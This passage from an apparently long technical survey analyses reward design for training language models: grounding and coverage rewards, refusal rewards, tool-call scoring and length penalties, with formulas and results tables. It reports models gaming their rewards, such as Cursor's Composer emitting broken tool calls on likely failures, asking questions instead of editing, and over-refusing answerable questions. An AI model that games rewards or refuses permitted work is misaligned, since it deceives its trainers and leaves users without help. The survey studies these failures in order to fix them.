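| G | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| C | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| G, plus small bonuses for supported detail and preference | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
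| 0.5 G + 0.5 C | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 G + 0.4 C + 0.1 preference | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |

With the grounding reward alone, the Llama model's answers contained fewer than half as many factual sentences and expected points as before. With the coverage reward alone, both models wrote far more, and Qwen's grounding fell by more than half.

The fall in grounding is less alarming than it looks, because a single unsupported sentence fails an answer and the answers had become much longer. If sentences failed independently, Qwen's scores would imply that about 91% of its sentences had support before training and about 94% after training on coverage. This is a rough calculation from averages over several tests, but it fits the training curves, in which the share of supported claims changed much less than the other two measures. The longer answers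 would still contain more unsupported sentences each.

The combined rewards improved both grounding and coverage in both models. The equal mix kept nearly all of the grounding gain for Llama but only about a fifth of it for Qwen. A small bonus for each additional supported sentence improved coverage much less than a rubric did, probably because the bonus is the same for a trivial fact as for the one the user needs.

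Wang and colleagues prefer the three-part reward because it was the only version that also improved on the original models in two kinds of task outside the training data. In creative writing, Qwen's win rate against a fixed opponent was 20.8% before training. It fell to 10.8% with the grounding reward and rose to 29.2% with the three-part reward. The coverage reward alone raised it further, to 37.6%. For Llama, the three-part reward raised the win rate only from 4.6% to 5.8%, and grounding was considerably worse than with the equal mix.

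Rewards for truth have a similar problem. Li and colleagues report that rewards based on the share of true claims consistently made models leave out more facts. Their own reward therefore also uses a checklist of verified facts that the original model could produce. If an answer states four of ten listed facts correctly, gets one wrong and omits five, its recall is 0.4 and its precision 0.8. An answer with a single correct fact has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.1. Adding the checklist gave the best balance of precision and recall across their tests, but it can only encourage facts that the original model could already produce.

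### Rewarding refusal when evidence is missing

When the documents do not contain the answer, the model should say that it cannot answer from them. A reward function can score this refusal as correct.

Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions that require several documents. They made unanswerable versions by replacing the relevant documents with similar but unhelpful ones. For these, the correct answer was a fixed code meaning "no result". Correct responses earned a bonus and incorrect ones an equal penalty, both rising from 3 to 7 during training. Smaller components covered format and general writing quality.

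Equal bonuses and penalties can encourage a model to refuse even when the evidence is present. Let u be the probability that the evidence is missing, and a the probability that the model answers correctly when it is present. Refusing is correct with probability u, and answering is correct with probability (1 − u) × a. A model that gets half of its answerable questions right therefore earns more reward on average by refusing whenever u is above one third, and this threshold is lower for less accurate models.

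Rajapakse and de Rijke tried to counter this with a relevance reward. A ranking model scores how relevant the model's reasoning is to the question, then subtracts the score of the most relevant single document. The result is positive only if the reasoning scores higher than every document, which should encourage the model to combine them. These are average percentages over four datasets:

| Measure | Before training | Without relevance reward | With relevance reward |
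|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals, evidence missing | 62.7 | 94.6 | 90.3 |
| Correct answers, only relevant documents | 43.3 | 48.5 | 54.4 |
| Wrong refusals, only relevant documents | 9.9 | 35.9 | 28.2 |
| Correct answers, unhelpful documents added | 40.0 | 44.1 | 53.5 |
| Wrong refusals, unhelpful documents added | 17.0 | 46.9 | 36.3 |

Training made the model much better at refusing when it should, but it also made wrong refusals much more common. The relevance reward improved the answers and reduced wrong refusals, but these remained more than twice as common as before training.

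The averages do not show a severe failure on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions where the model must infer steps that the documents do not spell out. With unhelpful documents added, the model wrongly refused 17.2% of these questions before training, 92.1% after training without the relevance reward and 85.6% with it. Rajapakse and de Rijke accept losing some answers for the sake of caution in fields such as medicine, where an unsupported answer can do more harm than a refusal. Their correctness reward, however, penalises a needless refusal exactly as much as a made-up answer.

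## Tool-use rewards

A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a program, such as a search engine or a booking system, and gives its arguments. Software runs the program and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. A developer can score this process at several levels, from the format of a single call to the outcome of the whole task.

Suppose a user writes, "If Rosa's is open on Friday, book a table for four at 7 p.m." The model has one tool for looking up opening hours and another for booking tables. In each row except the last, the example earns the reward at that level but would fail the check in the row below:

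| What the reward checks | What can still earn it |
|---|---|
| The call parses | A call to a tool that does not exist |
| The call runs without error | A booking for two people |
| The tool name and arguments are right | A correct lookup of the opening hours, which the model then ignores |
| The call contributed to the result | A lookup that the model uses, but without ever booking the table |
| The whole task succeeded | A correct booking after ten needless lookups |

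The simpler checks are easy to run and give a model useful feedback before it can complete a task, but a model can pass them without helping anyone. If the reward depended only on whether calls run, a model could keep earning it by looking up the opening hours repeatedly. A model can also complete a task without passing every simpler check. It might make a call that fails, read the error message, correct the call and finish the task, so a reward that required every call to run would penalise a useful recovery.

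Published designs differ in how finely they score a tool call. According to *MATCH* (2026), Tool-N1 gives an all-or-nothing reward, while ToolRL gives partial credit for the parts of a call. Tool-Zero also scores the parts but changes how strict the scoring is during training, and OTC adds a penalty for making more calls.

### Scoring a call against a reference

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained models on 4,000 examples that came with the correct tool calls. They split longer tasks into single steps, so the model had to produce only the next call or calls. The format reward is 1 if all the required parts of the output appear in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward compares the model's calls with the reference calls and adds three scores:

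- **Tool names:** the number of names that appear in both sets, divided by the number of different names in either set.
- **Parameter names:** the same fraction for the parameters of each reference call, added up over the calls.
- **Parameter values:** one point for every reference parameter with exactly the right value.

If there are several calls, the software pairs them with the reference calls in the way that gives the highest total, M. The largest possible total is

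S = 1 + (number of reference calls) + (number of reference parameters)

and the correctness reward is

R = 6 × M / S − 3

R ranges from −3, when nothing matches, to 3, when everything does. With the format reward, the total ranges from −3 to 4. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *GDPO* to compare two training algorithms.

In the restaurant example, suppose the model has already checked the opening hours. The reference is now a single call to a tool named book_table with four parameters: restaurant, date, time and guests. S is therefore 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. If the model asks for two guests instead of four, it gets 1 for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 3 for the values. M is 5, and R is 6 × 5/6 − 3 = 2. Other calls score as follows:

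| Call | Tool name | Parameter names | Values | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Two guests instead of four | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Number of guests left out | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.75 |
| cancel_table, with all four arguments right | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Two bookings, one for two guests and one for four | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No call | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The formula measures how closely a call resembles the reference, which can differ from how well it serves the user. A wrong number of guests scores higher than a missing one, so a model that doesn't know the number scores higher by guessing. Taken literally, the formula also gives a cancellation the same score as a booking for the wrong number of people. Making a second booking doesn't lower the score, because the tool-name score ignores repeats and the pairing keeps only the better match. The training code may handle some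 of these cases more strictly than the published formula.

The penalty for one wrong value, 6/S, also depends on how many parameters the tool has. It is 1 point here, 2 points for a tool with one parameter and 0.5 points for a tool with ten. The reward therefore penalizes a wrong account number less if the bank-transfer tool has more parameters.

Partial credit is still useful because it separates bad calls from slightly better ones, even when none of the four rollouts in a group is fully right. To measure the effect, Qian and colleagues made the correctness reward progressively stricter. These are overall accuracies, in percent, on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling:

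| Correctness reward | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.4 | 33.0 | 22.1 |
| Partial credit for all three parts | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Names must match exactly | 40.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 |
| All of a call's arguments must match exactly | 37.7 | 51.4 | 38.6 |
| All calls must match exactly | 36.7 | 51.4 | 36.0 |

Partial credit did best with every model, though it made little difference to the larger Qwen. The strictest reward hurt Llama and the smaller Qwen most, in different ways. Llama's accuracy on one standard set of calls was 74.4% with partial credit and 52.0% with the strictest reward. The smaller Qwen still wrote calls almost as well under the strictest reward, but it used tools more often when none suited the request. It correctly made no call in 56.4% of such cases with partial credit and in 12.2% with the strictest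 reward. The figure before training was 82.5%, so even training with partial credit made this model call tools unnecessarily more often.

Training on single calls also helped with whole tasks. Qian and colleagues gave the trained models a web search tool and tested them on Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require several facts, scoring only the final answers. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 44.0% for the smallest Qwen and from 52.0% to 60.0% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen. The reward contained no term for the number of calls, but the smallest model's searches per question rose from 0.61 to 1.19, while the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 1.77 to 1.32.

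### Scoring only the outcome

A reference call is a poor standard when many sequences of calls lead to a good result. When planning a holiday, for example, it can be fine to look up either hotels or trains first. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training tasks in which a program checks only the result that the model submits.

An AI agent built these tasks. For a category such as travel planning, it collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote tools for querying it. It then wrote a simple task, along with a solution and a verification function in Python. The solution could use only the tools and ordinary computation, and could not access the database directly. If the solution's result failed verification, the agent revised the solution or the verifier until it passed. The agent then made the task harder in stages, adding tools where necessary.

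One example asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. Some rules depend on earlier choices. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must have at least 4.0 stars, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. Finding a plan that satisfies every rule can take many tool calls, but a short program can check a finished plan.

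This process produced 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and the best competing model 62%. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Even so, if the model solved a task 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success. In the other groups, only a reward for individual tool calls could distinguish between the failures.

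Requiring the agent's own solution to pass catches a verifier that rejects that solution, but not one that accepts bad plans. For example, if the verifier omitted the rule against repeating restaurants, the correct solution would still pass, but so would a plan with the same restaurant every night.

A check on the final result also doesn't limit the number of tool calls. DeepSeek's reward for agent tasks included a length penalty, but the finished model still often checked its own work redundantly. In some tests, this made its rollouts exceed the 128,000-token limit and lowered its performance.

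### Bonuses for using tools

If a model seldom uses a tool, an outcome reward can rarely reinforce good use of it. Developers sometimes add a bonus for calling the tool, but a bonus for every call would also reward pointless calls. A common compromise is to give the bonus only when the final answer is correct.

The evidence for this kind of bonus is mixed. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about images. Rewarding the answer alone raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6% on document questions and from 66.2% to 70.6% on table questions. Adding a conditional tool bonus improved some results but not others. The paper's own method instead trains in stages and directly rewards how well the model uses the tools. Within that method, a graded tool reward did slightly better than an all-or-nothing one (39.1%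 versus 37.9% accuracy on chart questions), and the model made slightly more tool calls.

A correct answer after a tool call doesn't establish that the tool helped, because the model might have answered correctly without it. *ToolVision* (2026) addresses this by first comparing how often the model answers each question correctly with tools and without them. The size of the bonus then depends on the strength of the evidence that tools help with that question:

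R = correctness + 0.2 × format + w × bonus − 0.05 × (calls beyond six)

The weight w is 0.5 where the evidence is strong, 0.2 where it is weak and 0 for ordinary questions. The bonus is 1 only if the answer is correct, the model used at least one tool and no call failed. A correct, well-formatted answer with no failed calls therefore earns:

| Evidence that tools help | No calls | Two calls | Eight calls |
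|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Weak | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

This makes tools worthwhile only on questions where they seem useful. But the formula still treats a rollout that used the tool's output the same as one that ignored it, because w depends on the question, not the call. A single failed call also cancels the whole bonus, even if the model recovers, which could discourage the model from trying a tool that sometimes fails.

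Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, reward a specific way of searching. Their model sends several queries at once, then writes a short summary of the useful results. It earns 0.1 if it averages more than two queries per step, and another 0.1 if the correct answer appears in its summaries. They tested the parts on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. These are average accuracies over seven sets of questions:

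| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.6 |
| Without the summary reward | 40.4 |
| Without either extra reward | 39.7 |
| Also without the summary step | 38.6 |
| One query at a time, answer reward only | 37.4 |

The query bonus accounts for only 0.7 points of the improvement, the difference between the second and third rows. Letting the model send several queries helped more, even without a reward for doing so. The full method also used fewer search steps than Search-R1, an earlier search agent trained on final answers, and beat its average score of 33.6%.

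The bonus counts queries without checking whether they differ, so three versions of the same question earn as much as three useful ones. Wrong answers can also qualify for the bonus, because Liu and colleagues score answers by the words they share with the reference, and any overlap is enough. If the correct answer is "River Thames", "River Severn" shares one word, so it earns 0.5 for correctness and can also receive the query bonus. In training with GRPO, the query reward rose quickly while the answer reward improved more slowly, probably because sending three queries is much easier than finding the right answer.

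### Penalties for each call

Tool calls take time and often cost money, and more of them don't necessarily improve the answer. In Qian and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before training averaged 1.42 searches on Bamboogle and answered 69.6% of questions correctly. After it was trained to imitate 400 examples, it averaged 3.71 searches and answered 28.8% correctly.

An obvious remedy is to subtract a fixed amount for every call, but this can teach a model to give up. Suppose each call costs 0.1, and four rollouts for a hard question all give wrong answers:

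| Searches | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.34 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.45 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.45 |
| 6 | −0.6 | −1.34 |

The update makes the model more likely to answer without searching, on a question where it may need to search more. Keeping the penalty small doesn't prevent this, for the same reason as with the small format reward in an earlier example. Applying the call penalty only to correct answers would remove this effect, but all four scores would then be equal.

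A high penalty per call can also cancel the reward for a correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and each search loses 0.25, a correct answer after four searches scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with no searches. *CARE-PO* (2026) warns that an efficiency reward can make all the scores in a group equal.

OTC, a method from 2025, compares the number of calls in each rollout with a reference, the smallest number in any correct rollout in the group. If the correct rollouts used three, four and six searches, the reference is three. *CARE-PO* objects that this reference changes with the model, because it comes from the model's own attempts and not from what the task requires. One lucky guess without a search would lower it to zero, and three sensible searches would then look wasteful.

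Reports conflict on whether OTC reduces accuracy. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes it as reducing redundant calls without sacrificing correctness. *AdaTIR* (2026), which presents a competing method that accounts for question difficulty, found that OTC consistently reduced accuracy, in one case by 14.2%. *AdaTIR*'s own method made 44.4% fewer calls than its baseline and gained 6.6 points on the 2024 AIME, or about two questions.

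That comparison may be unfair to OTC. OTC's code is not public, so *AdaTIR* used its own implementation, and it limited all the methods to one tool call per question to keep training stable. Under that limit, a model can make fewer calls on a question only by not using the tool at all. OTC might do better on tasks where the model makes several calls and some are redundant.

*ToolSciVer* (2026) added OTC's efficiency term to the reward for a model that checks scientific claims against figures and text. Calls per example fell from 1.05 to 0.74 and the average response shrank from 2,760 tokens to 1,362, while accuracy rose by 4.24 points on one test and 5.14 on another. The test prompt encouraged tool use, so the version without this term probably had more opportunity to make unnecessary calls.

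A drop in tool calls during training is ambiguous on its own. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that a model with access to image tools went from about 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 training steps, and interprets this as the model learning to call tools only when they help. The same drop could occur if the model had nearly abandoned its tools, including on questions where they would have helped. Accuracy on questions that the model cannot answer without tools would help distinguish the two explanations.

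### Penalties for invalid actions

An invalid action is one the software cannot carry out, such as a call with a missing bracket or a move outside the board in a game. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play games, shop online and do simulated household tasks. The reward was 10 for success, −10 for failure and 0 for an episode with no clear result, with a penalty of 0.5 for invalid actions.

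The penalty is a fortieth of the gap between the rewards for success and failure. It stays small in training because Yang and colleagues' method subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Their experiments varied other parts of the method, so the penalty's separate effect is unknown.

A model can exploit a small penalty for invalid actions if taking one lets it avoid a larger loss. In Yang and colleagues' version of noughts and crosses, a game lasts at most eight turns. Even with a penalty of 0.5 per turn, an agent that made an illegal move every turn would lose only 4 points, compared with 10 for losing the game. Whether an agent could exploit this depends on how the game handles illegal moves, and it couldn't if they forfeited the game.

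A loophole of this kind appeared in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model with rewards based on users' reactions to the released version. The company can release an updated version about every five hours.

Cursor's Composer model calls tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never receive a negative reward. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as negative examples.

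Training could encourage broken calls even though they never entered the training data, probably because of how it affected valid calls. On hard tasks, valid calls usually led to failure, so training made them less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, the probability that valid calls lost went to other outputs. Broken calls could gain from this because training never made them less likely. On easy tasks, valid calls usually led to success, so training made them more common.

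The size of the penalty matters to the repair. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and the model succeeds on a task with probability p. An honest attempt then earns 2p − 1 on average:

| Reward for a broken call | When a broken call earns more than an attempt |
|---|---|
| 0, the same as discarding the example | p below 0.5 |
| −0.5 | p below 0.25 |
| −1, the same as failing | never |

A penalty smaller than the one for failure would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Jackson and colleagues do not report the size of Cursor's penalty or how common the broken calls became.

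Cursor also describes a subtler case, in which part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made to users' code. Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor could not treat every question as a failure. But the reward never made asking too many questions worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share of responses with edits.

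## Length penalties: the main designs and what they cost in accuracy

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a correct response the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out. Training on such a reward often makes responses longer. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on a trillion-parameter model, found that responses to simple questions the model got right on its first try kept getting longer as training continued, although the questions were no harder.

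The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every token, so it penalises outputs of the same length equally, whatever the reason for their length. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that predicts search queries, explains that a short output may reflect an easy request or a lazy guess, and a long one may contain padding or a necessary step. Developers have therefore tried more selective rules, which differ in what they compare the length with and which rollouts they penalise.

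### A soft penalty near the maximum length

Training software sets a maximum length for each rollout and cuts off anything longer. A cut-off rollout usually has no final answer, so it scores as wrong even if its reasoning was sound. The developers of *DAPO* regarded these scores as noise. When they excluded cut-off rollouts from the update, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 30% to 36%. They later added a penalty that grows as a rollout of length L approaches the maximum, M, from a starting point, S:

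penalty = 0 if L ≤ S

penalty = −(L − S) / (M − S) if S < L ≤ M

penalty = −1 if L > M

DAPO sets S to 16,384 tokens and M to 20,480. A right answer normally earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between S and M, earns 0.5. A right answer at the maximum length earns 0, which is still more than a short wrong answer earns. Adding the penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%, a gain of about one question out of 30.

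A developer who scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 has to halve this penalty. Otherwise a right answer at the maximum length would score the same as a short wrong one. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes this correction when adapting the penalty to agents with different budgets.

The penalty does not always help. *VL Norm* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a number puzzle wrote its shortest answers with DAPO's penalty, and attributes the model's limited exploration and performance to this. *DARTS* (2026) found that enlarging the penalty lowered performance on other tasks by 2% to 7%.

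The starting point matters too, as an experiment from September 2026 suggests. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to answer questions about long documents. The model first imitated a stronger one, then received a reward equal to the share of rubric criteria its answer met. In a variant, a length penalty started at 8,000 tokens and grew steadily until the reward reached 0 at 16,000. CL-bench, the test, counts an answer as right only if it meets every criterion:

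| Training | CL-bench score (%) | Median reasoning tokens | Median answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.8 | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Then rubric reward | 24.6 | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Then rubric reward with length penalty | 20.91 | 4,012 | 1,754 |

DAPO's penalty affects only rollouts close to the cut-off. Here, the model already wrote a median of 7,626 reasoning tokens before reinforcement learning, so the penalty must have affected many ordinary rollouts. The median then fell to about half the length at which the penalty began. Lengths vary a lot between rollouts, so the easiest way for a model to stay under a threshold is probably to write much less in general.

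The test has 1,899 tasks, so the 3.7-point gap between the two rewards is about 2.7 times its standard error if the scores are treated as independent samples. The 1.9-point drop below the imitation-only model is less certain. Neither comparison accounts for differences between training runs.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that a penalty starting at 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the model's reasoning but made its decisions less accurate. The released models use a budget of 3,072 tokens.

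### Comparing answers to the same question

Hard problems usually need more tokens than easy ones, so a fixed length threshold mostly affects hard problems. A relative penalty instead compares each rollout's length with the lengths of other rollouts for the same prompt.

Moonshot used such a penalty for its model Kimi k1.5. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, give the formula:

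λ = 0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

L_min and L_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest rollouts in the group. A right answer has λ added to its usual reward. A wrong answer has λ added only when λ is negative, so it can be penalized for being long but not rewarded for being short.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, multiply instead of adding:

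reward = correct × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

z = (L − mean) / std

Here "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers only. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose three right answers have 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. Their mean is 4,000 and their standard deviation about 1,633, so z is −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The sigmoid values are about 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77. With α = 0.4, the rewards are 1 − 0.4 × 0.23 = 0.91, then 0.80 and 0.69. Adding two wrong answers to the group shows how the formulas differ:

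| Rollout | Kimi k1.5, length weight of 1 | Arora and Zanette, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Right, 6,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 6,000 tokens | −0.5 | 0 |

If every answer in a group is wrong, Kimi's formula still gives the shorter ones higher rewards. This can teach a model to give up early on hard questions, as can a fixed penalty for each tool call. Arora and Zanette's formula gives all wrong answers 0 and, as long as α is below 1, gives any right answer a positive reward.

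Because the formula standardises length, right answers of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens would earn the same three rewards as in the example. This protects long answers to hard problems. But answers of 3,990, 4,000 and 4,010 tokens would earn those rewards too, so the formula can penalise a trivial difference as much as a large one.

Kimi's formula barely separates most answers when one has an extreme length. If four right answers have 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, the first three receive 0.50, 0.47 and 0.43. *ERR+* (2026) standardises the lengths and passes them through tanh, a function that levels off for extreme values. This only partly solves the problem, because one extreme length also inflates the standard deviation, which brings the other standardised lengths closer together.

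When every answer in a group is right, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels α, just as it can cancel a small weight on format. In the three-answer example, the shortest answer has an advantage of +1.22 whether α is 0.4 or 0.05. Arora and Zanette therefore leave out the division. When they restored it, answers quickly became much shorter and accuracy dropped sharply.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, for only 100 steps. With α = 0.1, its answers on MATH500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With α = 0.2, its answers on the 2024 AIME shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%. Accuracy fell further with α = 0.4.

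The penalty produced only part of this saving, because answers also became shorter when α was 0. Arora and Zanette report that models trained with α = 0.2 used 22% fewer tokens on the AIME than those trained with α = 0, and 77% fewer on GSM8K's school-level problems. If the AIME figure is for the same 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty accounts for about half of the 5,000 tokens saved. The much larger percentage saving on GSM8K suggests that the penalty mostly removes reasoning from easy problems.

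### Targets and hard limits

Arora and Zanette's α makes answers shorter or longer, but it cannot set a particular length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt and reward the model for meeting it. Their first formula asks for an exact length and their second for a maximum:

exact: reward = correct − α × |target − L|

maximum: reward = correct × clip(α × (target − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

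The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. Aggarwal and Welleck set α to 0.0003 in the first formula. Using the same value in both, right answers to a prompt with a target of 2,000 tokens earn:

| Length of right answer | Exact | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3,700 | 0.49 | 0 |

The exact formula penalises a model for stopping short of the target length, and *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* warns that a model can repeat itself to reach such a target. The maximum formula gives shorter correct answers a higher reward, and a correct answer slightly over the limit still earns more than a wrong one.

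Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 700 steps on the exact formula, then for 120 more with the maximum formula added. The average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems, but off by 20% to 40% on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The exact version was about 1% less accurate than a comparison model trained without a target, while the maximum version was as accurate as the comparison model.

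Other developers have adopted these formulas with small changes. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) uses a few fixed targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, to make the task easier to learn. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training for about 300 steps with the exact formula, then about 100 with the maximum one.

A hard limit needs no formula for length. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, discard everything after a set number of tokens and give 1 if the remaining text contains a right final answer, and 0 otherwise. This deliberately uses the cut-off scores that DAPO's developers tried to remove. To soften the effect, Hou and colleagues train in stages, with limits of 4,000, 3,000 and then 2,000 tokens. These are averages over four mathematics tests, which allowed the models up to 32,768 tokens:

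| Model | Tokens, before → after | Accuracy (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8 → 57.4 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7 → 63.2 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6 → 82.4 |

Accuracy fell most on harder problems. QwQ lost 1.3 points on MATH500 and 6.3 on the AIME. Training in stages helped the two smaller models compared with going straight to a limit of 2,000 tokens, but it did not help QwQ. Hou and colleagues also accepted some loss when they chose which version of a model to keep. They took the one with the shortest answers among those whose accuracy on a set of older AIME problems had fallen by no more than a tenth.

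### Penalising only right answers or mastered problems

Yuan and colleagues applied Kimi's penalty from the start of training on the Logic-RL puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. Answers quickly became very short, and accuracy became unstable or fell. Kimi's developers had applied the penalty only after ordinary training, because using it early could do harm.

Yuan and colleagues' own penalty applies only to correct answers, and L_min and L_max are calculated from those answers alone. A correct answer gets the full bonus of 0.5 if it is at most 200 tokens longer than the shortest one, and otherwise gets λ from Kimi's formula. For example, correct answers of 500, 650, 900 and 1,300 tokens get 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The length term is turned off for all answers whenever accuracy on the current batch is more than 5 points below its highest value so far. The 200-token and 5-point margins are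 the settings for the puzzles.

They compared several methods on the puzzles and on mathematics, using the DeepScaleR training recipe for the latter:

| Training | Puzzles: accuracy (%) | Puzzles: tokens | Mathematics: accuracy (%) | Mathematics: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length term | 79 | 2,632 | 47.2 | 3,072 |
| Kimi's penalty, added after training | 82 | 763 | 46.8 | 1,678 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 68 | 843 | 35.5 | 1,537 |
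| ThinkPrune | 76 | 793 | 45.8 | 1,621 |
| Yuan and colleagues' penalty | 93 | 535 | 48.0 | 1,700 |

The penalty also reduced the computation needed for training. Rollouts on the puzzles averaged 889 tokens over the whole run, compared with 1,477 without a length term. A penalty added after training cannot save those tokens. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the puzzles but by less than a point in mathematics.

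The comparison may be unfair to the rival methods. Yuan and colleagues' version of ThinkPrune uses a smoothly declining reward, whereas Hou and colleagues use a hard cut-off. Arora and Zanette's penalty lowered accuracy in mathematics by almost 12 points in this comparison, but by only 1 or 2 points in their own tests. DeepScaleR's recipe uses GRPO, and if Yuan and colleagues kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, they would have brought back the problem that Arora and Zanette warned about.

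*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* leaves open why length penalties are less prone to collapse when they apply only to correct answers. One likely reason is that they give the model no incentive to shorten wrong answers to problems it cannot yet solve.

Li, Duo and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, go further. Their method, developed at Xiaomi, penalises length only if every rollout for a problem is right:

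penalty = 0 if L ≤ median

penalty = −(L − median) / (longest − median) if L > median

If five right answers have 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens, the first three get no penalty, the fourth loses 0.5 and the last loses 1. The longest answer scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, but this does no harm because the group contains no wrong answers. The method penalizes length only on problems where every sampled answer is right, since these give no training signal about correctness. In the main experiment, such problems make up 10% of each batch.

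Li, Duo and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo model, which has 7 billion parameters, only on mathematics. These are results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at successive points in training:

| Step | Reduction in length | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 |

Cutting the first fifth of the tokens barely reduced accuracy, but further cuts reduced it more. Li, Duo and colleagues therefore recommend stopping when accuracy begins a sustained decline. Answers outside mathematics also became shorter. When AIME accuracy had dropped by 3 points, answers to programming problems were 31.8% shorter and accuracy on them was 3.7 points higher. They attribute this gain to fewer answers being cut off. On logic puzzles, answers were 22.1% shorter and accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

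Li, Duo and colleagues also recovered the lost accuracy by returning to a correctness reward, but the answers grew again. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters shortened its answers by 21% in 15 steps, but after 145 steps of ordinary training they were only 10% shorter than at the start. After a second round, the model's accuracy was more than a point higher than at the start, and its answers were only 3% shorter. MiMo also gained about a point of accuracy, and its answers ended up 3% shorter.

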